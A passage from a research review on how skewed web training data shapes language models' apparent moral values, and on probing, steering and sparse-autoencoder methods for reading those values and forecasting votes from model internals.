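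The text is also unevenly spread across regions. In Common Crawl's statistics for 2026, European domains supply 29.7 percent of pages, Asian domains 8.9 percent and African domains 0.6 percent. Another 45 percent are on .com or .net domains, which don't show where the writer lives.

A text's language is a poor guide to the community it came from. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) labels the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open corpora built from Common Crawl, by language and region. British English has 1.33 billion documents, while Malawian Chichewa has 546. Topics in Indian and American English differed far more than chance would explain, although the automatic topic labels often disagreed with human ones. In about a third of the language-region pairs studied, more than half the documents came from a single web domain, so a reading of such a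 region's norms could mostly reflect one website's editorial policy.

Developers then discard much of what the crawler collected. For Apertus, an open multilingual model, they kept only the top 10 or 33 percent of documents by quality in 20 large languages and sampled the other languages at random, according to *Apertus* (2025). A filter that scores polished prose higher would also keep more of the views of people who write that way.

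Publishers can also keep their own text out of training corpora. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for news outlets that governments own or heavily influence. Among English pages from these outlets, the share from outlets without editorial independence rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. The sharpest rise came in 2024, probably because independent broadcasters began blocking crawlers. The effect on English as a whole is small, since all state media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in 2025. The state media share is much larger in smaller languages, at 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages.

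The English FineWeb corpus covers crawls from 2013 to 2025, so if a norm changed during those years, the corpus mixes the old attitude with the new. Pages that stay online also count repeatedly. When Li and colleagues removed copies that recurred in different crawls, their 118 million articles fell to 58 million. Comparing early crawls with late ones is also risky because the coverage changed. European domains supplied under 5 percent of pages in 2015, so an apparent shift in values since then could reflect a larger share of European pages.

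### Text written by models

A growing share of web pages contain text that AI has written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026. The figure was close to zero before 2022 and has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 32.8 percent for pages only in English and 17.0 percent for pages with no English.

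AI text was also more common on rarely linked websites (27.5 percent) than on the most central ones (11.6 percent). The rarely linked sites include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, where one would look for ordinary people's views.

The total includes pages that a person wrote and a model polished, so many of them may still express a human opinion. But a model's wording also reflects its training, including the later training that turns it into an assistant. Anyone who reads values from a new model trained on this text will partly be measuring older models. Using only crawls from before 2022 avoids most of the problem, but misses every change in people's attitudes since then.

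### The moral direction in five languages

If text from different communities contains different norms, a model trained on many languages might learn those different norms, or it might learn norms mainly from English and apply them in every language. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, using the Darmstadt group's moral direction. They machine-translated the verbs and question forms into Arabic, Czech, German and Chinese, then computed the direction in each language, both in XLM-R, a multilingual model, and in a separate model for each language.

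Simply averaging the vectors of the words in a question mostly failed. In XLM-R, for example, the resulting English scores correlated at −0.30 with people's answers. The team therefore trained the models to produce a single vector for a whole sentence, using similar translated examples in every language. The correlations with the answers of Schramowski and colleagues' online participants then became high:

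| Model | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The table shows that all the models rank fairly obvious actions in much the same way as people do. It does not show that the models captured local norms, because the human answers were the same in every column. Schramowski and colleagues had not collected answers specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers, and had not chosen the questions to bring out cultural differences.

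XLM-R showed some signs of influence from English. Its German and English scores correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.89 between the separate German and English models. For Chinese and English, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. The languages agreed even more closely in an existing version of XLM-R trained on matched translations. Hämmerl and colleagues think this training more or less erased cultural differences.

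Next they scored film subtitles, which provide the same line in two languages. For each comparison they inspected the 500 English–German or English–Czech pairs whose scores differed most. If the models had learned cultural differences, some should have appeared here, but most of the large gaps looked like misreadings. XLM-R scored "Pure poison" at −0.69 but the German equivalent, "Pures Gift", at 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. "Ich erwürg dich!" (I'll strangle you!) scored 0.90. Czech sentences with the word for "generous" scored negative, and those with the word for "crowbar" very positive. The separate English model rated "Traitors like you!" as mildly good, perhaps because of "like you". These examples show that a gap between two languages can have nothing to do with culture, but not how common such errors are, since the team looked only at the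 most extreme pairs.

In the last test, Hämmerl and colleagues compared the models' scores for the five foundations in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with answers from earlier studies in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. They first had to simplify many questions, remove negations and reword statements that the models scored the wrong way round. These changes made the scores more coherent, but no model reproduced the average human pattern in any country, even in the relative importance of the foundations. Scores differed between languages, but not in ways that matched the differences between countries.

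The human data are hard to use as a comparison because the samples came mostly from universities and leaned left, and because people in the three Western countries seemed to differ more by politics than by country.

### Judgments that change with the language

Later studies tested larger models by asking them questions. Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave a newer version of the questionnaire to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo in eight languages, 100 times per language. The answers varied by language and by model. Aksoy concludes that the models adapt to linguistic and cultural contexts instead of imposing English norms on every language.

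Variation in a model's answers across languages is evidence of adaptation only if it follows the variation among people, and Aksoy's comparison gives limited support for that. No model fully matched human answers in the six languages with enough data, and the largest deviations were in Arabic and Japanese. All four models also gave higher scores for loyalty and purity in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese, which is the opposite of what research on several non-Western cultures would suggest. The very small p-values add little, because 100 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 100 people.

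*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In one of its four datasets, UniMoral, people had judged the dilemmas separately in each language, so neither translation nor an English answer key could explain the results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the local majority, the models averaged 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The low scores may partly reflect poorer understanding of the language, as in the subtitle test.

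UniMoral also includes people's scores on the moral foundations, and Farid and colleagues checked whether these scores predicted the models' choices. Care did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. Fairness was negatively associated with the choices in English and positively in Spanish. The test may have been too weak to detect some associations, but the pattern gives little reason to think that switching language makes a model adopt the values of the community that speaks it.

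The training text was more local than the values expressed in the answers. Farid and colleagues matched phrases in the answers of one model, OLMo 2, to documents in its training data. About 89 percent of the traceable sources for Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85 percent of those for Spanish answers were in Spanish. Matching phrases does not prove that a document caused an answer, but the result suggests that adding text in a language may not be enough to make a model's judgments match those of that language's speakers.

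### What a correction needs to know

One remedy is to use a separate corpus for each community, as van Loon and colleagues did for American cities. The researcher then has to know which community each text comes from. Using web addresses, Al Ghussin and colleagues could infer a region for only 26 percent of documents, and an address doesn't show the writer's age, religion or politics. Each corpus also has to be large enough. The separate Czech model, trained on 80 gigabytes of Czech, made fewer of the obvious mistakes than XLM-R, which had only 4.4. Volunteers can help, but slowly. Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025) reports that 67 people had contributed more than 4,700 addresses in languages other than English, whereas an average crawl captures 2.7 billion pages. Even in a corpus made up entirely of the imaginary town's own sentences, the practice would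 be rejected 69 percent of the time.

Reweighting deals with that problem. If the researcher knows that opponents write twenty times as much, she can count each of their sentences as one twentieth. The 200 sentences then count as 10 against 90, which gives the correct 10 percent. If she wrongly believes that opponents write only five times as much, the 200 sentences count as 40, and the estimate is 40/130, or 31 percent.

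The text alone does not show how much each person wrote. Two hundred sentences could come from ten people who wrote twenty each or from two hundred people who wrote one each. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes the same difficulty with reports of accidents and drug side effects, where the number of reports alone does not show how many events occurred or how likely people were to report them.

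Visokay and colleagues could reweight their sample of web pages because they had counts or estimates of how many pages of each kind exist. For values, the weights must represent people, including those who write nothing, so the researcher has to assume that silent people think like the writers who resemble them in age, sex or region. The Reddit experiment casts doubt on this assumption, since people's opinion of the discussion affected whether they took part.

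Researchers who calibrate on surveys don't need to know the writing rates. They ask a representative sample about some practices, measure how text scores relate to the answers, and apply the same correction to practices the survey did not cover. This works only if the relationship is the same for those practices. Suppose 69 percent of the sentences about a second practice also reject it, but everyone writes equally often, so 69 percent of people reject it too. A correction learned from the first practice would wrongly put the figure at 10 percent.

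Visokay and colleagues faced a similar problem with their AI detectors, which they calibrated on texts of known origin. One detector they used for English identified only 15 percent of the AI text in a multilingual test, so they estimated error rates separately for English and other languages. A calibration for values would likewise need survey answers from each community and for each broad kind of question. Researchers can check whether the calibration works for new questions and communities by leaving some of each out of the fitting, then comparing the corrected scores with the actual survey answers.

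## How are value features found in large language models?

The Darmstadt researchers found BERT's moral direction by looking for the direction along which 64 verbs differed most. Researchers who study newer models usually start with texts labeled, for instance, as describing a betrayal or not, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. This lets them look for loyalty, care and other values one at a time.

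### Contrasting texts and linear probes

The simplest method needs two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest. Set A might describe betrayals, and set B harmless oddities such as wearing pyjamas to a wedding. The researcher runs the model on each text and records the representation h at one layer, usually at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The direction is the *difference in means*:

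v = (mean of h over A) − (mean of h over B)

The researcher rescales v to length one and can then score any new text by projecting its representation onto v. The method works like subtracting one group of seed words from another, but with whole texts instead of words.

A *linear probe* is a small classifier that learns from the same labels. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

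P(A | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The weights also form a direction that points towards A. If the labels are scores instead of yes or no, a probe can predict them.

The two methods can give different directions for the same texts. In an invented example, the first number in a representation carries the value and the second carries the length of the text. The texts in A average (2, 6) and those in B average (1, 4). Those in A are longer because the betrayals happened to take longer to describe. The difference in means is (1, 2), which points more towards length than towards the value. But within each set, the first number has a standard deviation of only 0.5 and the second has one of 4, so length is a poor clue to which set a text belongs to. If the two numbers vary independently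 in bell curves, the best probe divides each difference in means by that number's variance. The weights are then 1/0.25 = 4 and 2/16 = 0.125, so the probe almost ignores length.

A probe can learn an incidental difference instead of the intended value if that difference reliably separates the sets of examples, as the brightness of the photographs did in the parable of the tanks.

### Sparse autoencoders

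Both of these methods find only what the researcher thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions without any labels, then rewrites each representation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + … + fₙ(h) dₙ + b

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ(h) is how strongly that feature is active for the current input. Training makes the sum match the original representation as closely as possible while keeping nearly all the activations at zero, which encourages each feature to specialise. For example, one autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has about 131,000 features for a representation of 4,096 numbers, but only 64 features are active at any token.

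The features come without names, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what those texts have in common. They still have to decide which features concern values, and they disagree about whether features are stable units.

### Steering

A probe may pick up information that the model never uses when it produces text. Steering tests for this by adding the direction to the representation while the model runs:

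h′ = h + αv

If the direction for loyalty affects the output, a positive α should make the answers more concerned with loyalty, and a negative α should make them less so. The same α can be a large change in one model and a tiny one in another, because their representations differ in length. Researchers can instead state the size of the change as a fraction ρ of the typical representation length at that layer.

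### Five moral foundations in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) combines difference in means, sparse autoencoders and steering. It studies seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each pair is a base model and its post-trained version.

Psychologists had written short scenarios for each of the five foundations, and GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style, giving just over 200 per foundation. In one scenario about emotional harm, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. A control set describes breaches of mere convention. Subtracting the average for the control set from the average for a foundation gives that foundation's direction. This contrast is better than the one between the Darmstadt lists of pleasant and unpleasant verbs, because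 the moral and control scenarios both describe people doing something they shouldn't. A standard sentiment program also did not rate the moral scenarios as generally more negative than the control scenarios, and it rated the loyalty scenarios as more positive.

The team then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. They projected the posts onto the directions and measured the gap between the scores of posts about a foundation and those of control posts. This gap is the average distance that one set of scores would have to move to match the other, divided by the spread within the sets.

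Across the seven base models and five foundations, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, and the AUC was above 0.55 in all 35 cases. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen post about the foundation scores higher than a randomly chosen control post, so guessing gives 0.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.16 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.55, and 0.71 to about 0.69. The weaker directions therefore separate the two groups too poorly to classify individual posts.

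These figures also come from each model's best layer, and picking the best of dozens of layers makes a result look better than it would at a layer fixed in advance. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the moral posts scored lower than the control posts in a third of the layers on average, when they should have scored higher. The test was demanding, though, because the directions came from tidy one-sentence scenarios and had to work on ordinary online arguments. Authority was typically the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest.

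### What post-training changes

Base models show this separation after learning only to predict text, so post-training is not needed to produce moral directions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) followed a small model, OLMo-2, through early training and found that similar directions formed within the first few thousand steps.

Post-training changes the directions, but Yu and colleagues found no common pattern. The separation for care rose by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the separation for sanctity rose by 0.25 in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separations for all five foundations fell, by 0.09 to 0.34, while Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed. The comparison uses the layer that worked best in the base model, so a foundation that moved to another layer would appear to have weakened. However, the Qwen2.5 models mostly showed no gain even when each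 version was read at its own best layer. Post-training left almost no layers in either Llama model where the direction pointed the wrong way.

Two assistants trained on similar text could give different readings of human norms because their developers trained them differently afterwards. A base model avoids that particular influence.

### Pushing the directions

To find out whether the directions affect output, Yu and colleagues steered each model while it answered a questionnaire on the moral foundations. The models did not write any text. The researchers took the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 and calculated the average. If a model gives 3 a probability of 0.2, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.3, its score is

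3 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.1

They tried seven push strengths, from −20 to +20 percent of the typical length of a representation. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose almost linearly with strength. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by no more than 2.25 percentage points in the eleven models tested, so pushing along the directions did not simply damage the models.

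The figure of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each combination the researchers searched all the layers and chose the one with the steepest rise among those where a line fitted well. Any smooth function also looks nearly linear over a small range. The size of the effect is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a slope of 1.42, so the strongest push raised its score by 1.42 × 0.2 = 0.28 points on the five-point scale. The base version of Mistral-7B had a slope of 0.13, so the same push added less than 0.03 points.

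Yu and colleagues also steered four of the models with sparse autoencoder features. For each foundation, they added together the ten features closest to its direction. This sum had at least as strong an effect as the original direction in 17 of 20 cases. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the features moved the scores for loyalty and authority, which the original directions had barely affected. But they also lowered that model's score on the knowledge test by about 3.4 points, compared with 0.6 for the original directions, so part of their strength may come from disturbing the model more.

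Some of the features look convincing, such as one that responds to graphic descriptions of suffering, including an account of flies killing rabbits. Others have little to do with morality, even though GPT-5.1 wrote the feature descriptions and five human annotators checked them. One feature assigned to authority responds to mentions of assistants and assistant professors, and one assigned to fairness responds to discussions of how strong medical evidence is.

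A change in questionnaire answers shows that a direction influences how the model answers questions about itself, but not that the model would treat people differently. Yu and colleagues did not measure side effects such as changes in bias or refusals. They did steer models from authority towards care and test them on other questionnaires. Answers about Schwartz's values changed as expected in 76 percent of cases, compared with about half by chance. Answers about political ideology changed as expected in only 4 of 14 models.

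### Do the results support moral pluralism?

Moral Foundations Theory is pluralist, meaning that it treats concerns such as care and loyalty as distinct. A rival account holds that people condemn all wrongs because they perceive someone harming someone else. Yu and colleagues argue that their results support pluralism, since the models separate moral content along several dimensions rather than one scale of harm.

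However, averaging five sets of texts almost inevitably produces five different directions. Texts about disloyal teammates will differ from texts about disgusting food even if readers condemn both for the same reason. Separating each foundation from the control posts also doesn't show that the foundations are distinct from one another.

When the team compared the foundations directly, they found less evidence of pluralism. In all 14 models, loyalty and authority nearly coincided, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, although the theory groups fairness with care. Only care and sanctity were usually distinct. Yu and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality.

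Reblitz-Richardson offers a better test of whether models represent morality as one direction or several. He trained a separate probe for each of six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) on pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic. The cosines between probes would be near 1 if there were a single moral direction and near 0 if the foundations were unrelated. The average was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. Under the same procedure, six non-moral concepts, including tense and grammaticality, averaged 0.013.

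To interpret the average cosine of 0.26, suppose each direction has length one and consists of a shared part of length *c* and a part of its own at right angles to all the other parts. The cosine between any two directions is then *c*², so about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared and the rest is its own. This proportion depends on the method, since the average cosine is considerably higher with differences in means than with probes.

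This result fits neither extreme. The non-moral concepts were more separate than the moral ones, so separateness alone is poor evidence for a theory of morality. The shared part might be a general sense of wrongness, as one would expect from the rival account, but it might also be emotional intensity, which Reblitz-Richardson did not test. He found no sign of the theory's division between concerns about individuals and concerns about groups, but his test could not have reached the usual threshold for significance, because there are only ten ways to split six foundations into two sets of three. The models were also small, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the sentences.

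Even a clear result would be better evidence of how people write about wrongs than of how they judge them, because people could judge every wrong by the harm it does and still write about treason and incest in very different words.

### From abstract values to concrete events

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models connect the definition of a value, such as curiosity, to examples of it in stories. It used six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Its ten values differ from Schwartz's ten and include patriotism, equality, courage and curiosity, but also rest and satiety.

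GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about each value and 400 unrelated ones. It also scored every word in short explanations of these sentences from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value, and the researchers trained the probes on the scored explanations. They then applied the probes to stories, such as one about children who find a hidden diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it. The probe for curiosity should respond to this story even though the word "curiosity" never appears. In all six models, the probes responded more to stories about their own value than to stories about other values, and the same was true for explanations of decisions.

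This is good evidence that the probes detect more than the name of a value. It is less clear that they detect anything more specific than a topic, because stories about patriotism, food and rest differ in many ways. A probe for curiosity also responds when curiosity is relevant, whether the writer admires it or blames it for an accident.

Steering changed how the models judged stories and which of two actions they chose, but not how they judged abstract descriptions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may act as stable anchors inside the model. A simpler explanation, which they partly acknowledge, is that the models were already almost certain about the abstract descriptions, whereas the researchers had removed the stories on which the models were very certain. Steering that raises a probability from 50 to 73 percent would raise one of 99 percent only to 99.6 percent, so the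 same effect would be nearly invisible.

### When "security" means passwords

A probe for a value can easily learn the situations in which the value tends to come up. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, encountered this problem when they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without Schwartz's value of security. The security texts often contained words like "digital", "online" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in the security texts, 22 were not among the most frequent words in the other set.

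GPT-4o rewrote each text so that the character acted on the opposite value, changing the setting and sentence structure as little as possible. This solved much of the problem. The number of unshared words fell from 22 to 8, and the remaining ones, such as "safe" and "unpredictability", concerned the value itself. Three people checked 200 of the texts across all ten values and found at least 95 percent of them suitable. About 100 pairs were enough for each value.

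For steering, Jin and colleagues calculate the smallest push that makes the probe report the value with a chosen probability P₀:

ε = [ln(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − (w · h + b)] / |w|

Suppose the weight vector w has length 2 and w · h + b is −1, which corresponds to a probability of 27 percent. Reaching 90 percent requires raising w · h + b to about 2.2, so the push is (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6. If the probability is already high enough, the method does not change the representation.

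Three people judged that steered answers from Llama-2-7b-chat put the target value first in 79 to 87 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when the model was instructed to play someone with that value. But steering every input lowered the model's accuracy on tests in four unrelated subjects from 47.6 to 27.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Jin and colleagues added a detector that switches steering on only when a question involves values, which brought accuracy back to 45.5 percent.

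### Do the directions form Schwartz's circle?

The directions that Jin and colleagues found partly match Schwartz's theory. Values from the same region of his circle tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposites, including security and self-direction. This may be because all ten directions share a component, like the shared wording that Pellert and colleagues had to subtract from their questionnaire statements.

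In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) subtract the average direction. They place 20 values around the circle, 18 degrees apart, so neighbours should have a cosine of about 0.95 and opposites a cosine of −1. They then compare these predictions with the cosines between directions in the model. The best method, which uses sparse autoencoder features, gave a rank correlation with the theory of 0.51 in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.33 after post-training. An ordinary difference in means gave 0.46 before post-training and 0.24 after. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) also reports a roughly circular arrangement, in the directions shared by the values a model expresses unprompted and those it expresses on request.

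Some steering methods train a vector directly to change the model's answers, rather than deriving it from the difference between texts. In *Steering Geometry*, these vectors steered about as well as the others, but their correlations with the circle were only 0.03 to 0.12 in the base model. A vector can therefore make a model talk as if it valued tradition without being related to the vectors for conformity and security in the way the theory predicts. Successful steering is not enough to establish what a vector means.

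### Tracking values through a conversation

Most of these studies examine a single text or answer. Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, used a probe to track Schwartz's values through ten-turn conversations. Their probe, trained on about 67,000 texts from three existing collections, scores all ten values at once. Crowd workers had labelled two of the collections, and people working with GPT-4 had scored the third, which consists of model-written text.

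For Qwen3-14B, the probe had an AUC of 0.82 for yes-or-no labels and a rank correlation of 0.66 with the numerical scores. The total hides large differences between values:

| Value | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.80 |
| Security | 0.76 |
| Benevolence | 0.72 |
| Universalism | 0.60 |
| Self-direction | 0.50 |
| Hedonism | 0.39 |
| Tradition | 0.34 |
| Power | 0.24 |
| Stimulation | 0.18 |
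| Achievement | 0.05 |

The ten figures average only 0.46. The overall correlation is probably higher because it also reflects how well the probe predicts which values tend to score high in general. For achievement, the probe's average error was just 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests the true scores hardly varied. Joseph and Morgan had the same difficulty using word vectors to measure beliefs that varied little.

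In the conversations, another model played a user facing a decision, such as whether to leave a stable job for a freer but riskier one. After every turn, the researchers subtracted one value's score from its rival's. Without steering, all three assistants they tested leaned towards self-direction over security and towards universalism over power. When the user and the steering pushed in opposite directions, whichever pushed towards the value the assistant already favoured won in 39 of 48 cases.

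Single answers were a misleading measure of how well steering works. Written instructions to favour self-direction gave that value a large lead in Qwen3-14B at first, but most of the lead was gone by the second turn. Steering the model's representations towards security often produced repetitive text, and the model's coherence score fell from 83.5 to 25 out of 100 even when the user also wanted security.

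The readings are less certain than these patterns suggest. The comparison of universalism with power relies on one of the weakest scores in the table. The probe was trained on isolated texts, and Liscio and colleagues did not check its readings of conversations against human judgements. The probe also reads the last token after the model has processed the whole conversation, so a shift towards the user's value could partly reflect the user's words.

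### Who decides what is correct?

The studies differ in what they treat as the right answer:

| Study | Source of the texts or labels | What the results were compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Psychologists and GPT-5 mini | Human-labelled posts; the models' questionnaire answers |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Non-moral concepts; groupings in the theory |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o | Ratings by three other models |
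| Jin and colleagues | GPT-4o, with human spot checks | Judgements by GPT-4o and three people |
| Abootorabi and colleagues | Mainly two existing collections about values | Schwartz's circle |
| Liscio and colleagues | Crowd workers; people working with GPT-4 | Other labels from the same collections |

Labels from models are cheap and consistent, but agreement between models is weak evidence about people. GPT-4o and the three models used to check the stories in *BACH-V* were trained on similar text, so they could all mislabel patriotism in the same way. Testing models against a theory has a different drawback. If people in some country value both security and self-direction highly, a model that represented their values accurately would match the theory's circle less well than one that had only learned the theory from psychology textbooks.

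The human labels are the best of the three for deciding whether a text concerns loyalty. But the people who labelled the Reddit posts identified the moral concern in each post and were not asked how much they cared about loyalty themselves.

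## Do a model's internals say more about people than its answers do?

Researchers can get a language model's estimate of what people think by asking for it. Reading the estimate from the model's representations takes more work, because it requires access to the network, labelled examples to train a probe and a way to choose layers. If the two estimates are equally good, the extra work adds no evidence about people. Elections are convenient for comparing them, since representative surveys record how people of different ages, incomes and opinions voted.

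### Forecasting votes from inside a network

*Reading Between the Tokens* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using a method called mechanistic forecasting. The study used seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2, plus Qwen3-14B. It covers six national elections held between 2019 and 2024 in Canada, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, with more than 24 million configurations of model, election, described voter and prompt.

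The researchers began with voting-advice websites such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which publish each party's responses to short political statements. For each party, they trained a linear probe on representations from the middle and later layers to distinguish that party's positions from the others'. The probe's weights, W, give a direction for the party.

Next they looked for parts of the network that push the model towards naming the party. Each layer contains a block whose output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the text:

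m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

Engineers call the v's "value vectors", but the term has nothing to do with human values. Adding mᵢvᵢ raises a word's score by mᵢ × (e · vᵢ), where e is the vector the model uses to score that word. If m is 2 and e · v is 0.5, the score rises by 1, which multiplies the word's odds by about 2.7 as long as the other words' scores stay the same. Ball and colleagues selected the vectors whose cosine with W was extreme for their layer, then kept only those for which reversing the vector's contribution made the party's name less likely.

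The models then read first-person descriptions of voters. Each description gives an age, gender, education, income, employment, left–right position and views on immigration and inequality, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "I vote for the party". The team wrote ten versions of the wording. For each description they recorded the multipliers and computed a score for every party:

A = average of mᵢ × cos(W, vᵢ) over the party's vectors

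Finally, they combined the scores of many described voters, whom they had sampled to match the make-up of the survey. This gave, for example, an estimate of how a party's voters divide between age groups. They made the same estimate from the probabilities that the model gave to the party names as its next word, and compared both with the survey, weighted to match the census:

Δ = (distance of the answers from the survey) − (distance of the internal reading from the survey)

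A positive Δ counts as a win for the internals. Two equally good methods would each win about half the time.

### Where the internal readings came closer

The internals often beat the model's answers, but the pattern varied by country. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they had high win rates for age, education and employment. For household income, they did well in Canada and had mixed results in the United States. In New Zealand, they did worse on demographic attributes but better on views about immigration and inequality. In Germany, they did well on demographics but had low win rates for immigration. For left–right position, they did best in the United Kingdom and much worse in the Netherlands.

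Win rates were higher in post-trained models than in base models for most countries. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that post-training moves a model's answers away from survey results.

Several controls show that the method detects something about parties. The probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on a measure of classification accuracy, compared with 0.33 for probes trained on shuffled labels. The researchers also amplified the selected vectors while models processed 1,280 unrelated questions, such as which ice cream a described voter would order. This made party names more likely, whereas amplifying random vectors had no significant effect.

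The probes learn from party positions that the model does not see when it answers, which could make the comparison unfair. As another control, the researchers added such positions to the prompt. The answers still did worse than the internals for most parties. But each prompt contained only one example per party, while the probes learned from the larger collection, so the probes still had more information.

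### Choosing the better estimate afterwards

Some of the reported gains depend on already knowing the survey results. In one analysis, Ball and colleagues calculate how much errors in parties' vote shares would fall if one used the internal estimate wherever it is more accurate than the answers. Suppose the answers miss a party's share by 4 points among young voters and 10 among old ones, and the internals miss by 10 and 4. Each method is off by 7 points on average. Picking the better estimate for each group reduces the average error to 4, but one needs the survey results to know which estimate is better. Two equally poor methods would produce the same kind of gain, provided their errors differ.

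The win rates avoid this problem because they include the losses, but they don't reflect the size of each win or loss. Averaging the two estimates would be a fairer way to combine them because it requires no survey.

The researchers also propose a rule for deciding in advance when to use the internals. It relies on *normalised entropy*, which measures how evenly a distribution is spread:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_N log p_N) / log N

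With two options, entropy is 1 for an even split, 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for unanimity. The rule is to use the internal estimate when the entropy of the model's own answers exceeds 0.85. A forecaster can calculate this entropy before any vote, so the rule is usable in principle.

The supporting analysis is weaker. To relate entropy to the size of the gain, the researchers focused on cases with a positive Δ, which excludes every case where the internals did worse. Suppose that at high entropy the internals gain 10 points half the time and lose 10 points the other half, and that at low entropy they gain or lose 2 points equally often. On average, the internals have no advantage in either group. But among the gains alone, the average is 10 points at high entropy and 2 at low entropy, so the rule appears to work. Ball and colleagues report consistent improvements above the threshold, but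 they don't make clear whether that result also excludes the losses. A more convincing test would choose the threshold using five elections, then apply it to every attribute in the sixth.

A real forecaster would have had party positions and census figures on age and education, but would have needed a survey to learn how many voters want less immigration, a figure the method uses to sample the described voters. Four of the six elections also took place before any of the seven models existed, so the models' training text may include discussion of the results. This affects both estimates, so it matters more for the claim to forecast than for the comparison.

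### Readings that hardly differ between groups

A year earlier, the same four researchers had been much more doubtful about using models in place of surveys. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of the method to 14 models and the 2021 German election. Most models spread their internal party scores too evenly, and to much the same degree for every kind of voter. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the normalised entropy was between 0.96 and 0.98 for every group. In the survey, it ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 for voters at different points on the left–right scale, because people on the far left, for example, favour different parties from Germans as a whole.

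The base version of Qwen2.5-7B came closest to the overall election result, but its entropies did not match those of the survey. So a model can get the national totals nearly right and still be wrong about who votes for whom.

The poor differentiation may be partly due to how the earlier study chose its vectors. It used the 20 most closely aligned with each probe, without checking that they made the party's name more likely. Ball and colleagues (2026) report that amplifying vectors chosen without this check had no consistent effect.

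However, an internal reading that barely varies could still be more accurate than the model's answers in many of the 2026 comparisons. Suppose 20 percent of all voters and 26 percent of one party's voters are over 70. If the party's internal score is the same at every age, it contains no information about how older people vote. The estimate then reproduces the age mix of the described voters and gives 20 percent, an error of 6 points. If the model's answers exaggerate the link between age and party and imply 45 percent, their error is 19 points.

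This might explain some of the success with demographic attributes, where parties often differ only moderately. A useful baseline would be to assume that every party's voters have the same mix of ages, incomes and education as the electorate as a whole. Only an improvement on that baseline would show that the internals contain knowledge about particular groups.

### Asking for the whole distribution

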